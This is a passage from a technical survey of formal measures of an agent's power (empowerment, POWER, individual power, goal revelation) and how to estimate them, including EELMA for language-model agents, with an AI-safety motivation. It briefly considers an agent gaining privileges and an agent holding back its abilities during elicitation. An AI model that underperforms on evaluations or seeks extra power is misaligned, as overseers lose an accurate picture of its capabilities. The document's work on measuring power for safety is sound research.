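Whether one power is greater than another can depend on the agent's goals. With four possible outcomes, one power might let an agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. Another might let it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that values one outcome at 0 and the rest at 1 has an expected utility of 1 with the first power and 5/6 with the second. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0 has an expected utility of 1/3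 with the first and 1/2 with the second. A ranking that predicted one agent's choice would therefore be wrong about the other's. Tarsney concludes that any notion of power that ignores how agents come by their goals must either leave some pairs of powers unranked or fail to predict behaviour.

None of his four relations ranks the two-sure machine against the four-noisy one, but a random agent is more likely to choose the two-sure machine. At least half the time, its favourite outcome is A or B, and it can get either for certain from that machine. When its favourite is C or D, it sometimes still chooses the two-sure machine because A or B is nearly as good. If the rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, it chooses the two-sure machine 61 percent of the time. But its average reward, which POWER measures, is slightly higher at the four-noisy machine.

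Incompleteness matters less when an agent could gain absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, because inclusion ranks absolute power above every position that lacks it. The four-sure machine gives absolute power in its small world. Tarsney thinks such arguments will predict much more about AI systems with a real chance of gaining near-absolute power than about systems in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people face rivals and must give things up to gain more power.

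### Individual power

The measures so far assume that an agent will make the best use of its position, or they simply ignore how it behaves. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, wanted a measure for people, who make mistakes and form mistaken expectations about others. Their measure starts from a list of possible goals, each of which is a set of states in which it holds. For each goal g, it uses a model of how the person would behave if she were pursuing g, and calculates her capability:

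- C(g) = 1 in a state where g already holds.
- C(g) = 0 if everything has ended without g.
- Otherwise C(g) = γ × the expected value of C(g) in the next state.

Capability is thus the probability that she attains the goal, reduced by the discount factor γ for each step it takes. Individual power combines the capabilities for all the goals:

I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

The exponent ζ (zeta) determines how much unreliable goals count. With ζ = 2, a goal that a person would attain half the time counts a quarter as much as a certain one. Someone who can attain any one of k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits of power, whatever ζ is.

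Heitzig and Potham derive this formula from seven conditions:

1. Power depends on how attainable the goals are, not on which goals they are.
2. Power rises continuously with each capability.
3. A goal that is equally attainable in two situations does not affect which of them gives more power.
4. Adding a goal that the person cannot attain changes nothing.
5. Moving some capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power.
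6. Delaying every goal equally does not change which of two situations gives more power.
7. The power a person has in two unrelated situations adds up.

Conditions 1 to 4 require the measure to add up some function of each capability. Condition 5 makes that function curve upward, and condition 6 narrows it to a power of the capability with an exponent above 1. Condition 7 requires the logarithm. In an earlier version, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), the same researchers simply chose the logarithm so that power would be in bits.

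Condition 5 is the easiest to dispute. Suppose someone can attain each of two goals with probability 1/2, then exchanges this for certainty of attaining one and no chance of attaining the other. With ζ = 2, her power rises from −1 bit to 0. But if her actual goal is equally likely to be either one, she will succeed half the time both before and after the exchange. Whether she has gained power depends on whether reliability is valuable in itself, perhaps because it lets her plan.

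### The three machines compared

For the three machines, the goals are taken to be the four outcomes, with no discounting and an agent that always gives the best command. The four-noisy machine has a capability of 0.7 for each goal, so individual power is log₂(4 × 0.7²) = 0.971 with ζ = 2, and log₂(4 × 0.7) = 1.485 with ζ = 1. The last column of the table shows the probability of obeying that the noisy machine would need to match the two-sure machine, if its errors stayed evenly spread.

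| Measure | Two-sure | Four-sure | Four-noisy | Reliability needed to match two-sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 1 bit | 2 bits | 0.643 bits | 81% |
| Individual power, ζ = 2 | 1 bit | 2 bits | 0.971 bits | 71% |
| POWER, independent uniform rewards | 0.667 | 0.8 | 0.680 | 67% |
| Option value, same rewards | 0.167 | 0.3 | 0.180 | 67% |
| Individual power, ζ = 1 | 1 bit | 2 bits | 1.485 bits | 50% |

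All the measures rank the four-sure machine first. They rank the other two differently because they penalise unreliability to different degrees, and the reliability of 70 percent falls in the middle of the range. Under individual power, the order of these two changes at ζ = 1.94. Heitzig and Potham consider ζ = 2 a natural choice, but their conditions require only that ζ be above 1, which allows either order.

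The list of goals also affects the result. If every combination of outcomes, such as "A or C", counts as a goal, individual power with ζ = 2 is 3.58 bits at the two-sure machine and 3.33 bits at the four-noisy one, a much wider gap than before.

Without noise, these conflicts disappear. For a machine that can produce any of k outcomes with certainty, empowerment and individual power are both log₂ k, while POWER is k/(k + 1). All three rise with k, so they rank such machines in the same order.

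Oberman rejects both POWER and empowerment for his own purposes. He objects that POWER requires a distribution of reward functions and treats luck as control. An agent that received a high reward whatever it did would have high POWER but no influence. Empowerment avoids both problems, but it is measured in bits, and we can't tell from a loss of two bits what a person can no longer attain by her own standards.

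### Measures that break the order

A measure belongs to Layer 2 only if it preserves the feasible-set order. Oberman includes empowerment, but the original version, in which the agent chooses all its actions in advance, does not qualify. On the four-noisy machine with a second turn, an agent that reacts to the first outcome can get any outcome it wants with probability 0.91. The feasible set therefore contains that of a one-turn machine that produces the chosen outcome 91 percent of the time. Yet when actions are chosen in advance, the two-turn machine scores 0.643 bits and the one-turn machine 1.42. A version of empowerment that allows reactive plans avoids this contradiction.

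Option value can also fall when the agent gains an option. In the land example it was 2, but it would drop to 0 if the planner gained a third use that was worth 20 whatever the planner learned, because the planner would always choose that use. Option value follows the order on the three machines only because every command has the same average reward before the agent learns what the outcomes are worth.

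Individual power can violate the feasible-set order when extra choices make people more likely to err. Heitzig and Potham give the example of a menu on which each item meets a different goal. Suppose that a diner is ten times as likely to pick the item she wants as any particular other item. On a menu of k items, she gets what she wants with probability 10/(k + 9). With ζ = 2, her power is highest with nine items, at 1.47 bits, and a menu of 100 gives her −0.25 bits, less than a menu with a single item. The feasible-set order never ranks a menu lower for having more items, since she could ignore the extra ones. Heitzig and Potham intend the drop in power, because they do not want an AI system to overwhelm people with choices. A result proved for the feasible-set order therefore need not hold for their measure when people make mistakes.

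### Goal revelation

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, connect individual power to empowerment through a third quantity. Imagine an observer who knows that a person has one of N equally likely goals but not which one. Goal revelation is how many bits the observer learns about the goal, on average, by watching the states the world goes through. They prove that

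floor from individual power ≤ goal revelation ≤ information generated by the person's actions ≤ empowerment.

Empowerment, as defined here, allows reactive plans and counts every state along the way. It is a maximum, so it can't be less than the information the person's actual behaviour generates. Goal revelation can't exceed that information, because a goal affects the world only through what the person does.

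The floor comes from imagining that the observer guesses that the person wanted whatever she got. This guess is right at least as often as she succeeds, and anyone who can guess that well must have learned something. If no course of events satisfies two goals at once, a standard result called Fano's inequality gives the minimum:

floor = log₂ N − h(e) − e log₂(N − 1), where e = 1 − 2^I / N

Here I is individual power, and h(e) is the entropy of an event with probability e. With ζ = 1 and no discounting, e is the person's average failure rate across the goals. If e is above (N − 1)/N, which is no better than random guessing, the floor is 0. Otherwise, higher individual power always means a higher floor.

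We can work out the chain for the three machines with ζ = 1. A person at the two-sure machine who wants C or D has no useful command, so suppose she gives command 1.

| Machine | Floor | Goal revelation | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sure | 0.208 bits | 0.811 bits | 1 bit |
| Four-sure | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Four-noisy | 0.643 bits | 0.643 bits | 0.643 bits |

At the four-noisy machine, all the bounds hold with equality because the goals are equally attainable and the errors are evenly spread. But the measures can still rank positions differently despite the chain of bounds. The floor and individual power with ζ = 1 are both higher at the four-noisy machine than at the two-sure one, while empowerment is lower.

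Ruiz-Serra and colleagues distinguish two reasons why an observer may fail to learn a person's whole goal. First, people with different goals may act the same way, as those who want A, C or D do at the two-sure machine. If a hundred goals led to only two kinds of behaviour, watching a person could never reveal more than one bit about her goal. Second, different actions may lead to the same events, as at the four-noisy machine.

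According to the authors' disclosure, the language model Claude drafted the text and did the derivations under the direction of one of them. The inequalities behind the chain are standard, and the small examples are easy to check by hand.

### A board of switches

High empowerment does not ensure that a person can attain any of her goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues imagine someone in a hall with four rooms and a board of seven switches. Each of her possible goals is to enter one of the rooms. A robot decides whether the doors or the switches respond to her, and she has three steps.

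If the robot enables the switches, at each of the three steps she can flip one of the seven or wait. That makes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits of empowerment, but she cannot enter any room. If it enables the doors instead, she can enter one of four rooms at one of the three steps or stay in the hall throughout, which makes 13 histories, or 3.70 bits.

| What the robot enables | Empowerment | Goal revelation | Capability for each goal |
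|---|---|---|---|
| Switches | 9 bits | 0 bits | 0 |
| Doors | 3.70 bits | 2 bits | 1 |

A robot that maximised her empowerment would therefore lock every door, and with more switches or more steps it would prefer the board by an even wider margin. The result also holds if only the final state counts, rather than the whole history, because she can leave the board in 64 positions (6 bits), while the doors give her five possible final places (2.32 bits).

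POWER is also wrongly higher with the switches than with the doors if every final state has an independent uniform reward. Its value is then 64/65, or 0.98, with the switches and 5/6, or 0.83, with the doors. Individual power would have the same fault if every position of the board counted as a goal. As with the painted casings, both measures avoid the error only if somebody decides that the rooms matter and the switches don't. The feasible-set order does not rank the two arrangements when all reward functions count, but it ranks the doors higher when only the rooms affect the reward.

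### A scrambled interface

A person can also reveal her goal while always failing to attain it. In another example from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, she has one of two goals, and her interface gives her what she asks for 90 percent of the time. The rest of the time it fails, and the failure looks the same whichever goal she had. Someone then swaps the wiring so that asking for one thing produces the other, and she keeps using the interface as before.

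An observer learns 0.9 bits about her goal in both cases, since each goal still leads to its own outcome, and empowerment is also 0.9 bits in both. But her capability for each goal falls from 0.9 to 0, and the floor falls from 0.531 bits to 0. Relabelling the goals never changes goal revelation, so any formula based on revelation alone gives the same value before and after the swap. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues credit Reddy, Levine and Dragan with noticing a similar problem in assistive interfaces, where randomly shuffling the keys doesn't change how much information a user's commands carry about the next state.

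The feasible set does not change either, because if she learned about the swap, she could ask for the opposite of what she wanted and succeed as often as before. She is therefore as powerful as before by measures that assume the best possible behaviour, but powerless by individual power, because its model of her behaviour includes her mistake. The difference matters most for people who don't understand the systems they use. Individual power is also only as accurate as its model of the person.

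### How often the measures disagree in random worlds

The board and the scrambled interface were designed to make the measures differ. To see how much they differ in less contrived cases, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 small worlds with 50 states each. In every state a person chose one of eight actions, each leading to one of five outcomes with randomly drawn probabilities. Every outcome was a possible goal, and the person always took the action most likely to achieve her goal.

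The chain of bounds held in all 50,000 states. Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 and the floor 0.274. The researchers then ranked the 50 states of each world by each quantity. They compared the rankings with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for no relation and −1 for opposite orders.

| Quantities compared | Average rank correlation | Worlds where both have the same best state |
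|---|---|---|
| Empowerment and goal revelation | 0.75 | 57.8% |
| Goal revelation and the floor | 0.62 | 41.8% |
| Empowerment and the floor | 0.58 | not reported |

Since the floor rises with individual power, the last row also compares empowerment with individual power at ζ = 1. Two measures with a correlation of 0.58 order about 79 percent of pairs of states the same way. The measures agree on the best state far more often than the 2 percent expected by chance, and near misses were common. The state with the highest floor was in the top tenth for goal revelation in 88.2 percent of worlds.

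These figures probably overstate how well the measures would agree elsewhere. Every outcome was a goal, so there was nothing like the useless switches, and the person always knew what her actions did. Agreement also fell as the worlds grew. The correlation between empowerment and goal revelation dropped from 0.86 with three outcomes and four actions to 0.70 with eight outcomes and twelve actions, and even these larger worlds lasted only one step.

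## What it takes to estimate power outside a toy world

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues knew every probability in their random worlds because their program had generated them. An exact calculation of empowerment requires the probability of every result of every action, lists of the possible states of the world and the actions available at each step, and a horizon. Even with all of this, the calculation soon becomes too long. An agent with 10 actions and a horizon of 20 steps has 10²⁰ possible sequences. A computer checking a billion of them a second would need about 3,200 years for one starting state.

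The computation required also grows with the number of states. *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Mohamed and Rezende, 2015) gives the computation for the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm as the number of action sequences times the square of the number of states. If each state is a 20-by-20 image of black or white pixels, there are 2⁴⁰⁰ states, or about 10¹²⁰. Computing POWER or attainable utility doesn't require evaluating every action sequence, because a program can work out the best action in each state from the values of the states that may follow. But the program still has to go through every state, and repeat this for every reward function.

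A real deployment lacks most of what the calculation needs. The software agent with the administrator's password acts by typing text, and there are about 3.6 × 10³⁹ strings of just 20 keyboard characters. A full description of its state would include the contents of every disk and the other programs and people using the servers, since they affect what a command will do. Nobody has a table of how likely each string is to lead to each state. The evaluator can choose the horizon, but has little guidance on how. In *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control*, Chung, Shah and colleagues (2026) found that their simulated robots were very sensitive to this choice and that a longer horizon did not always help.

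### Guessing the actions from the result

Mohamed and Rezende's way round the problem is to learn from samples. To estimate how much uncertainty about the agent's actions remains once the result is known, they train a neural network, called a decoder, to guess the actions. This puts a floor under the mutual information:

I(A; S′) ≥ H(A) + E[log₂ q(A | S′)]

A is the sequence of actions, S′ is the final state, and q(A | S′) is the probability the decoder gave to the actions the agent took. The starting state stays fixed. The two sides are equal if the decoder's probabilities are the true ones, and any other decoder makes the right-hand side smaller. The right-hand side is called a variational lower bound.

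Suppose an agent at the four-noisy machine gives each command equally often, so H(A) is 2 bits. After outcome A, the ideal decoder gives command 1 a probability of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each. With this decoder, the bound equals the true value of 0.643 bits. A decoder that always gives each command 0.25 lowers the bound to 0 bits. An overconfident decoder that gives the likeliest command 0.97 and the others 0.01 each lowers it to −0.02 bits, because three times in ten the actual command is one it gave a probability of only 0.01.

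Mohamed and Rezende repeat the following steps:

1. The agent tries sequences of actions, and the program records the starting state, the actions and the final state.
2. The decoder learns to predict the actions from the two states, one action at a time, so it never has to list whole sequences.
3. A second network learns to favour sequences that the decoder can identify from their results. This replaces the maximisation in the definition of empowerment.
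4. A third network, trained together with the second, learns to output an estimate of empowerment for any starting state.

The computation required now grows only in proportion to the horizon and the number of actions. But the last step fits one network's output to another's, so the final estimate is approximate and may exceed the true value.

They tested the method in worlds with at most 400 states, where they could still calculate the exact values. The agent had five actions and a horizon of five steps, and the networks saw only images of 20 by 20 pixels. In a world of two connected rooms, the estimates had a correlation of 1.00 with the exact values and an R² of 0.90, which suggests that the estimates ranked the positions correctly but were somewhat off in size. In more complicated worlds they had no exact values, so they checked whether the resulting behaviour made sense. An agent that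 moved towards higher estimates built a wall to hold back flowing lava, and another kept away from a predator.

### Picking the true result from a line-up

Contrastive estimation replaces the guess with a multiple-choice question. A network sees an action and K candidate results, of which one really followed the action and the rest come from other occasions. It gives each candidate a probability of being the true one, and the estimate is

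log₂ K + average of log₂ (probability given to the true candidate).

A network that chooses at random gives the true candidate a probability of 1/K and scores 0 bits. A network that always gives it a probability of 1 scores log₂ K bits, the maximum. With 1,024 candidates, the estimate cannot exceed 10 bits, however much power the agent has.

The estimate also falls short when the true value is below that ceiling. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues, 2025) shows that even a perfect network cannot reach the true value with a finite number of candidates. At the four-sure machine, for instance, a false candidate is sometimes identical to the true one, so the network can only split its probability between them. The best possible estimates for machines with equally likely, sure outcomes are as follows.

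| Sure outcomes | True value | Candidates | Best possible estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 bits | 4 | 1.32 bits |
| 4 | 2 bits | 64 | 1.97 bits |
| 1,024 | 10 bits | 1,024 | 9.17 bits |
| 1,048,576 | 20 bits | 1,024 | just under 10 bits |

Ryu and colleagues' formula gives a limit of 1.19 bits for the first row. That is too low for this machine, but they are right about the shortfall. The last two rows matter more for safety. If an agent went from a thousand possible outcomes to a million, the best possible estimate would rise by less than 1 bit.

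Their remedy is to add one more possible answer to the question, that none of the candidates is the true one. The network then has to learn how many times likelier a result is after a given action than in general, not just which candidate looks best. Averaging the logarithm of that ratio gave the most accurate estimates in their tests. But the average is no longer a lower bound, so it can be too high as well as too low.

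### Small pushes and water-filling

For robots and other physical systems, a simpler approach is to treat the world as if it responded in proportion to small changes in the actions:

final state ≈ where the plan leads + F × (changes in the actions) + noise

F is a table of how much each part of the final state would move if the agent changed each action slightly. If the changes in action and the noise are both Gaussian (bell-shaped), the problem splits into separate directions in which the agent can push the world. Each direction carries ½ log₂(1 + p/n) bits, where p is the effort the agent puts into it and n is the effective noise, which is smaller where a push has more effect. The remaining problem is how to divide a limited total effort among the directions.

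The answer is called water-filling, because it resembles pouring water into a vessel with an uneven floor. Suppose two directions have effective noise of 0.1 and 0.5, and the total effort is 1. Filling both to a level of 0.8 takes 0.7 units of effort in the first direction and 0.3 in the second, and gives 1.84 bits. An equal split gives 1.79 bits, and putting all the effort in the first direction gives 1.73. With a total effort of only 0.3, the agent should ignore the second direction, because the level in the first would reach only 0.4, below the second's noise of 0.5.

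The standard version calculates the sensitivities around a plan of doing nothing, even though the agent will act. Chung and colleagues calculate them around candidate plans instead. At each moment their program tries many variations of the current plan, estimates empowerment along each by water-filling, improves the plan and carries out its first action. They tested it on simulated pendulums that started hanging down. The task reward was 1 whenever the pendulum was nearly upright and 0 otherwise, so a planner using only this reward had no signal for improving its plan and failed every time. The table gives the share of time spent upright after the swing-up phase, with the range across four planning methods.

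| System | Empowerment alone | Empowerment and task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 23–59% | 78–100% |
| Pendulum on a cart | 22–81% | 60–100% |
| Double pendulum | 0–3% | 0–86% |

With the double pendulum, two of the four planning methods failed even with both objectives. A simulated one-legged hopper got up after a fall and settled in a crouch, which Chung and colleagues had not expected to be its most controllable position. The experiments show that the estimate is useful for steering, but they did not compare it with an exact value. The method also needs a model of the system's dynamics and many simulated runs. It usually could not be applied to a software agent, because it relies on varying actions slightly, and a command to delete a file cannot be varied that way.

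### Values for many goals at once

An estimate of POWER needs the attainable utility of many reward functions. An agent can learn these values from experience, as AUP agents do, but learning each one separately takes a lot of computation. Successor features share the work. A successor feature is the expected discounted total of some feature of the future under a given policy, such as how much time the agent will spend in a certain room. If a reward function is a weighted sum of features, the value of the policy is the same weighted sum of its successor features:

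reward = Σ wⱼ × featureⱼ, so value = Σ wⱼ × successor featureⱼ

Once an agent has learned the successor features of, say, 50 policies, an evaluator can draw thousands of sets of weights, find the best of the 50 policies for each, and average the results without further learning. But the average will be too low if the 50 policies leave out good ones. If the agent at the four-sure machine has learned only commands 1 and 2, the average with independent uniform rewards is 2/3, although the machine's POWER is 4/5. The evaluator's choice of features also limits which goals the average can include.

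Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, study an average of this kind, in which an agent learns a set of skills, then uses the best one for a randomly drawn reward. They prove that in worlds with finitely many states, and with suitably scaled Gaussian rewards, the average is at least about half the mutual information between skills and later states, measured in nats. Empowerment therefore guarantees a certain ability to achieve random goals, but ranking states by empowerment can differ from ranking them by that ability. In one of their examples, a state with reliable access to two outcomes has more empowerment than a state with less reliable access to three, but the second offers higher average rewards. The two-sure and four-noisy machines differ in the same way.

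The guarantee does not hold in continuous worlds with smooth rewards. An agent that could place a pointer at any of a million distinguishable positions within one millimetre would have about 20 bits of empowerment, but it would gain almost nothing from the choice if nearby positions have nearly equal rewards. Ji, Levine and colleagues prove that this mismatch can be arbitrarily large. Their experiments use only small grids. On one grid, an agent seeking empowerment fetched a key that opened more of the map and then moved to the middle.

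### Learning skills in larger worlds

In a companion paper, *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) try to make such estimates work at a larger scale. They train two policies together. One receives a random code, the "skill", and learns to act so that a contrastive classifier can identify the code from the later state. The number of skills the classifier can distinguish when the policy starts in a given state estimates empowerment there. The other policy learns to reach states where this estimate is high. This is a closed-loop version of empowerment because skills can react to what happens.

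In Craftax-Classic, a survival game with 17 actions and observations of 1,345 numbers, the agent regularly unlocked 7 or 8 of the 22 achievements after a billion training steps, without any reward for them. The best result the researchers found for earlier agents without outside rewards was about 5.5. The agent collected materials, made tools and, early in training, built shelters. In two other tests, a four-legged robot walked to a ball and kicked it in different directions, and a robot gripper moved close to a set of blocks and knocked them about. Mohamed and Rezende's method and a later one, LatentGCE, did much worse on the robot tasks.

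These successes depended on what the researchers chose to measure. In Craftax, they measured empowerment only over the agent's inventory, because otherwise the agent might have gained empowerment by controlling its hunger or health, including by making them worse. The robot walked to the ball when the measure included only the ball's position, but to the middle of the arena when it also included the robot's body.

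The estimates could also be wrong. When they took the robot's whole body into account, one version of the classifier picked up tiny differences in posture and gave high mutual information for behaviour of no interest. The same version worked best in Craftax, where the alternative collapsed. Ji, Lin and colleagues recognised the bad estimates by checking other things, such as the robot's distance from the ball. Someone measuring an unfamiliar system might not know what to check.

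### What samples cannot prove

A low estimate is weak evidence of low power. A decoder that gives every command a probability of 0.25 would yield 0 bits at both the four-noisy machine and the four-sure machine. The contrastive estimate has the same weakness, and so does an estimate based on skills, since the agent may have failed to learn some of them. A lower bound can show that an agent has at least a certain amount of power, but a safety check usually requires an upper bound, to show that the agent has no more than a certain amount.

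*The Geometry of Empowerment* contains a formula that could provide one:

empowerment = min over q of [max over p of D(p‖q)]

Here p is any distribution of later states that the agent can bring about, q is a reference distribution chosen by the evaluator, and D(p‖q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures in bits how far p departs from q. Since empowerment is the smallest value over all references, any single reference gives an upper bound. At the two-sure machine, a reference with equal chances of A and B gives exactly 1 bit, but the evaluator must know everything the agent can bring about. If the agent had an undiscovered command that produced C, the bound would be false. A reference with equal chances of all four outcomes gives a bound that holds even if there are undiscovered commands, but that bound is 2 bits for all three machines.

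Restricting an agent, rather than observing it, can give a useful upper bound on its empowerment. If an agent can affect the outside world only through a single yes-or-no answer, it has at most 1 bit of empowerment over that world, whatever it knows, though that bit may still be important. An agent that can run commands on a server isn't limited to such a narrow channel.

Large values are hard to establish even from below. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider any method that takes N independent samples and gives a figure that is below the true mutual information at least 99 percent of the time, whatever the true distribution may be. They prove that, for N of at least 50, the figure will be no higher than

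2 ln N + 5 nats

at least 96 percent of the time. With 1,000 samples the limit is about 27 bits, and with a million it is about 47. To establish 100 bits by such a method, one would need roughly 90 trillion samples.

The reason resembles the birthday paradox. Suppose someone draws 1,000 tickets from an urn, putting each back, and no two are alike. That is the expected result whether the urn holds a hundred million different tickets or a trillion, so a method that must almost never overestimate has to allow for the smaller number. The same applies to a log in which every result is new. McAllester and Stratos point out that the theorem covers only methods that make no assumptions about the distribution. They propose another estimator that gave realistic results for large values in their tests, but it guarantees neither a lower nor an upper bound.

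Simple counting instead gives estimates that are too high. If a log contains 1,000 different commands, each followed by a different screen, treating the observed frequencies as the true probabilities gives almost 10 bits, even if the commands had no effect. An evaluator can reduce this error by testing the decoder on enough data not used to train it. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) notes that researchers often validate estimators with fresh data at every training step, which makes them look more accurate than they would be with a limited sample. It also reports that a few samples are sometimes enough for accurate estimates if the data have a simple underlying structure.

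No estimator is best everywhere. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) found that the existing lower bounds became either badly biased or highly variable when the true mutual information was large. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (2026) finds that methods that model the whole distribution handle large values better but need complex models even for simple relationships. It also finds that methods based on distances between neighbouring data points, which need little computation, remain the best choice for small samples with few dimensions. An evaluator would therefore need a rough idea of an agent's power before choosing an estimator.

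### The untried action

More data on the actions an agent takes doesn't reveal what its untried actions would do. Suppose a log shows 500 uses of command 1, always followed by A, and 500 uses of command 2, always followed by B. The agent may be at the four-sure machine, with 2 bits of empowerment, or at a machine where commands 3 and 4 produce A and B again, with 1 bit. More entries like these would not distinguish the two. Similarly, the software agent that only installs updates leaves the same sort of log whether or not its password would also let it delete the backups.

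EELMA, an estimator for language-model agents, avoids this problem by calculating effective empowerment from their recorded interactions, but an estimate of capacity can't avoid it. The agents in the simulations above tried out actions, which works only if they try enough of them. Ji, Lin and colleagues note that LatentGCE, for example, needs data that cover the possible action sequences well wherever empowerment is high, and that this coverage is harder to get as the world grows. Trying out actions can also be dangerous. Running a command is the surest way to learn what it does, but on a live server it could destroy the backups. Testing on a copy of the server is safer, though the copy will lack the people and outside services that the real one deals with.

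An agent with a world model can predict what its actions would do without taking them. Jung and colleagues' agent learned its model from a record of what its actions did, whereas earlier work had assumed that the transition probabilities were known. The model was a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a result and how uncertain that prediction is. To look several steps ahead, the agent fed each prediction into the next, then estimated empowerment from samples of the predicted outcomes. It also used these estimates to decide where to explore, which improved the model.

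This approach assumes that an untried action resembles the ones the agent has tried. That is reasonable for a pendulum, where a slightly harder push has a slightly larger effect, but two commands that differ by one character may do entirely different things. Errors also build up along a plan. If a model predicts each step correctly 99 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it will predict all the steps of a 20-step plan correctly only 82 percent of the time. Even a well-calibrated model can understate power in unfamiliar territory. If it predicts the same wide range of outcomes for several actions, the agent will appear to have little control over what happens. Mohamed and Rezende avoided world models partly because accurate ones are hard to build.

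The other partial answer is deliberate elicitation, which means giving the agent goals and seeing which ones it can achieve. At the four-sure machine, an evaluator could ask the agent for each outcome 25 times. If the agent produced A every time it was asked, the evaluator could be 95 percent confident that its success rate for A was at least 89 percent. Success at all four goals would show that the agent has close to 2 bits of empowerment, even if it normally gives only command 1. Rewarding success during further training might bring out abilities that a simple request does not.

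Failure is much harder to interpret. If the agent never produces D, there may be no command for D, or the agent may not know the command, or it may know it and be holding back. Elicitation gives evidence of a limit only if the agent tried its best, the evaluator thought of the goals that matter, and the test resembled the deployment. Evaluators can reduce the doubt about effort by giving the same account to a more capable agent or a human expert, as companies do when they hire people to attack their own systems. The account permits anything the expert manages to do with it. The original agent may not be able to find the same route, but that may change when its developers replace it with a better model.

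## Empowerment estimates for language-model agents

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner estimate a software agent's effective empowerment from logs of the commands it typed and what followed, since nobody can try every command it might type. Their algorithm is called EELMA (Estimating Empowerment of Language Model Agents). Concern about power-seeking prompted the work. Their project plan, *Scaling Empowerment Estimation of a Language Model Agent*, gives the example of an agent that gains elevated system privileges. Its empowerment should rise even if nobody has listed privilege escalation as a warning sign. The version of *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML is mostly about assessing an agent's abilities without writing test tasks, and includes one experiment on gaining access.

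### How EELMA works

EELMA learns from many records of three texts each: what the agent observed, what it did, and what it observed at some later point in the same run. The later point is a random number of steps ahead, more often near than far. The program then works as follows:

1. An existing text-embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, giving similar lists to texts with similar meanings. A small network shortens each list to 32 numbers.
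2. Another network scores how well a later observation fits the earlier one. It trains on batches of 256 records, learning to pick out the true later observation from the 256 in the batch.
3. The same kind of training produces a score for how well a later observation fits the earlier observation and the action together.
4. EELMA subtracts the score without the action from the score with it, and averages the difference over the records.

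With ideal scores, the difference for one record is

log₂ [P(later observation | earlier observation, action) / P(later observation | earlier observation)]

If an agent gives the four-sure machine each command equally often, outcome A has a probability of 1/4 for someone who doesn't know the command and 1 for someone who knows it was command 1, so the record scores log₂ 4 = 2 bits. On the four-noisy machine, a record scores log₂ (0.7/0.25) = 1.49 bits if the machine obeyed and log₂ (0.1/0.25) = −1.32 bits if it produced another outcome. The machine obeys seven times in ten, so the average is 0.643 bits, the same as in the earlier calculation.

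A single record can therefore score below zero without any error, but the true average is a mutual information, which is never negative. EELMA sometimes gives negative averages, which Song and colleagues attribute to limited data and imperfect training. For example, if an action makes no difference, the true ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0, but a network that has learned a ratio of 0.94 gives −0.09 bits. The two scores also contain unknown constants that cancel only approximately, which can shift the readings up or down. Comparisons between readings are therefore more trustworthy than the readings themselves.

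The estimate is the difference between two lower bounds, so it is not itself a lower bound, although Song and colleagues describe it as one. Each round of training gives a figure for mutual information that tends to be too low and cannot exceed 8 bits with 256 candidates. If the figure without the action falls further short of the true value than the figure with it, the estimate will be too high.

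### Where the information comes from

EELMA can be used without knowing an agent's goals, but it requires logs of varied behavior, because effective empowerment is zero for an agent that always acts the same way. To get more varied logs, the experimenters gave the agents random goals in the games and had language models write extra tasks for the websites.

Varied goals can also create information unrelated to an action's effects. Suppose an agent announces which room it wants to visit and then walks there. The announcement predicts where the agent will be but doesn't cause it to move. If the recorded observation leaves out the agent's goal, EELMA will attribute the later position to the announcement.

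The theory behind EELMA depends on this kind of link. Song and colleagues adapt a proof by Vivek Myers and colleagues that, under certain assumptions,

√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β/e) × average reward over many goals

Here β is how consistently the agent picks better actions over worse ones, e is about 2.718, and the reward includes a bonus for varied behaviour. An agent with high effective empowerment must then do fairly well on average. The proof assumes that the reward functions are uniformly random, the agent can reach every state, and the probability of an action rises exponentially with how good it is. It also concerns a future so distant that the present action has no effect on it, so the action is informative about that future only because both depend on the agent's goal. The proof therefore gives a reason to expect EELMA to track how well an agent pursues its goals, but little information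 about what a single action causes.

EELMA also considers only one action at a time. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026) calls the same quantity "action empowerment" and uses it as a baseline for a method that considers whole skills. An agent's later actions also affect where it ends up, so a single action usually determines little of the result. This helps explain why EELMA's average estimates are mostly well below 1 bit.

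### Tests in two games

The first tests of EELMA used games small enough to check its estimates by counting. In Gridworld, the agent pushes boxes out of its way to reach a target cell on a small grid. In the Tower of Hanoi, it moves disks between three rods, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. GPT-4o-mini played Gridworld many times from random starting positions. The experimenters counted how often each action led to each later state and calculated the mutual information directly from these counts. EELMA's estimates had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with the calculated values.

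The experimenters also had a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, rewrite each state as an English sentence, varying the wording as much as possible. The table gives the average values in bits.

| Game | Counting, original states | EELMA, original states | Counting, paraphrases | EELMA, paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 0.134 | 0.149 | 0.011 | 0.155 |
| Tower of Hanoi | 0.295 | 0.223 | 0.082 | 0.025 |

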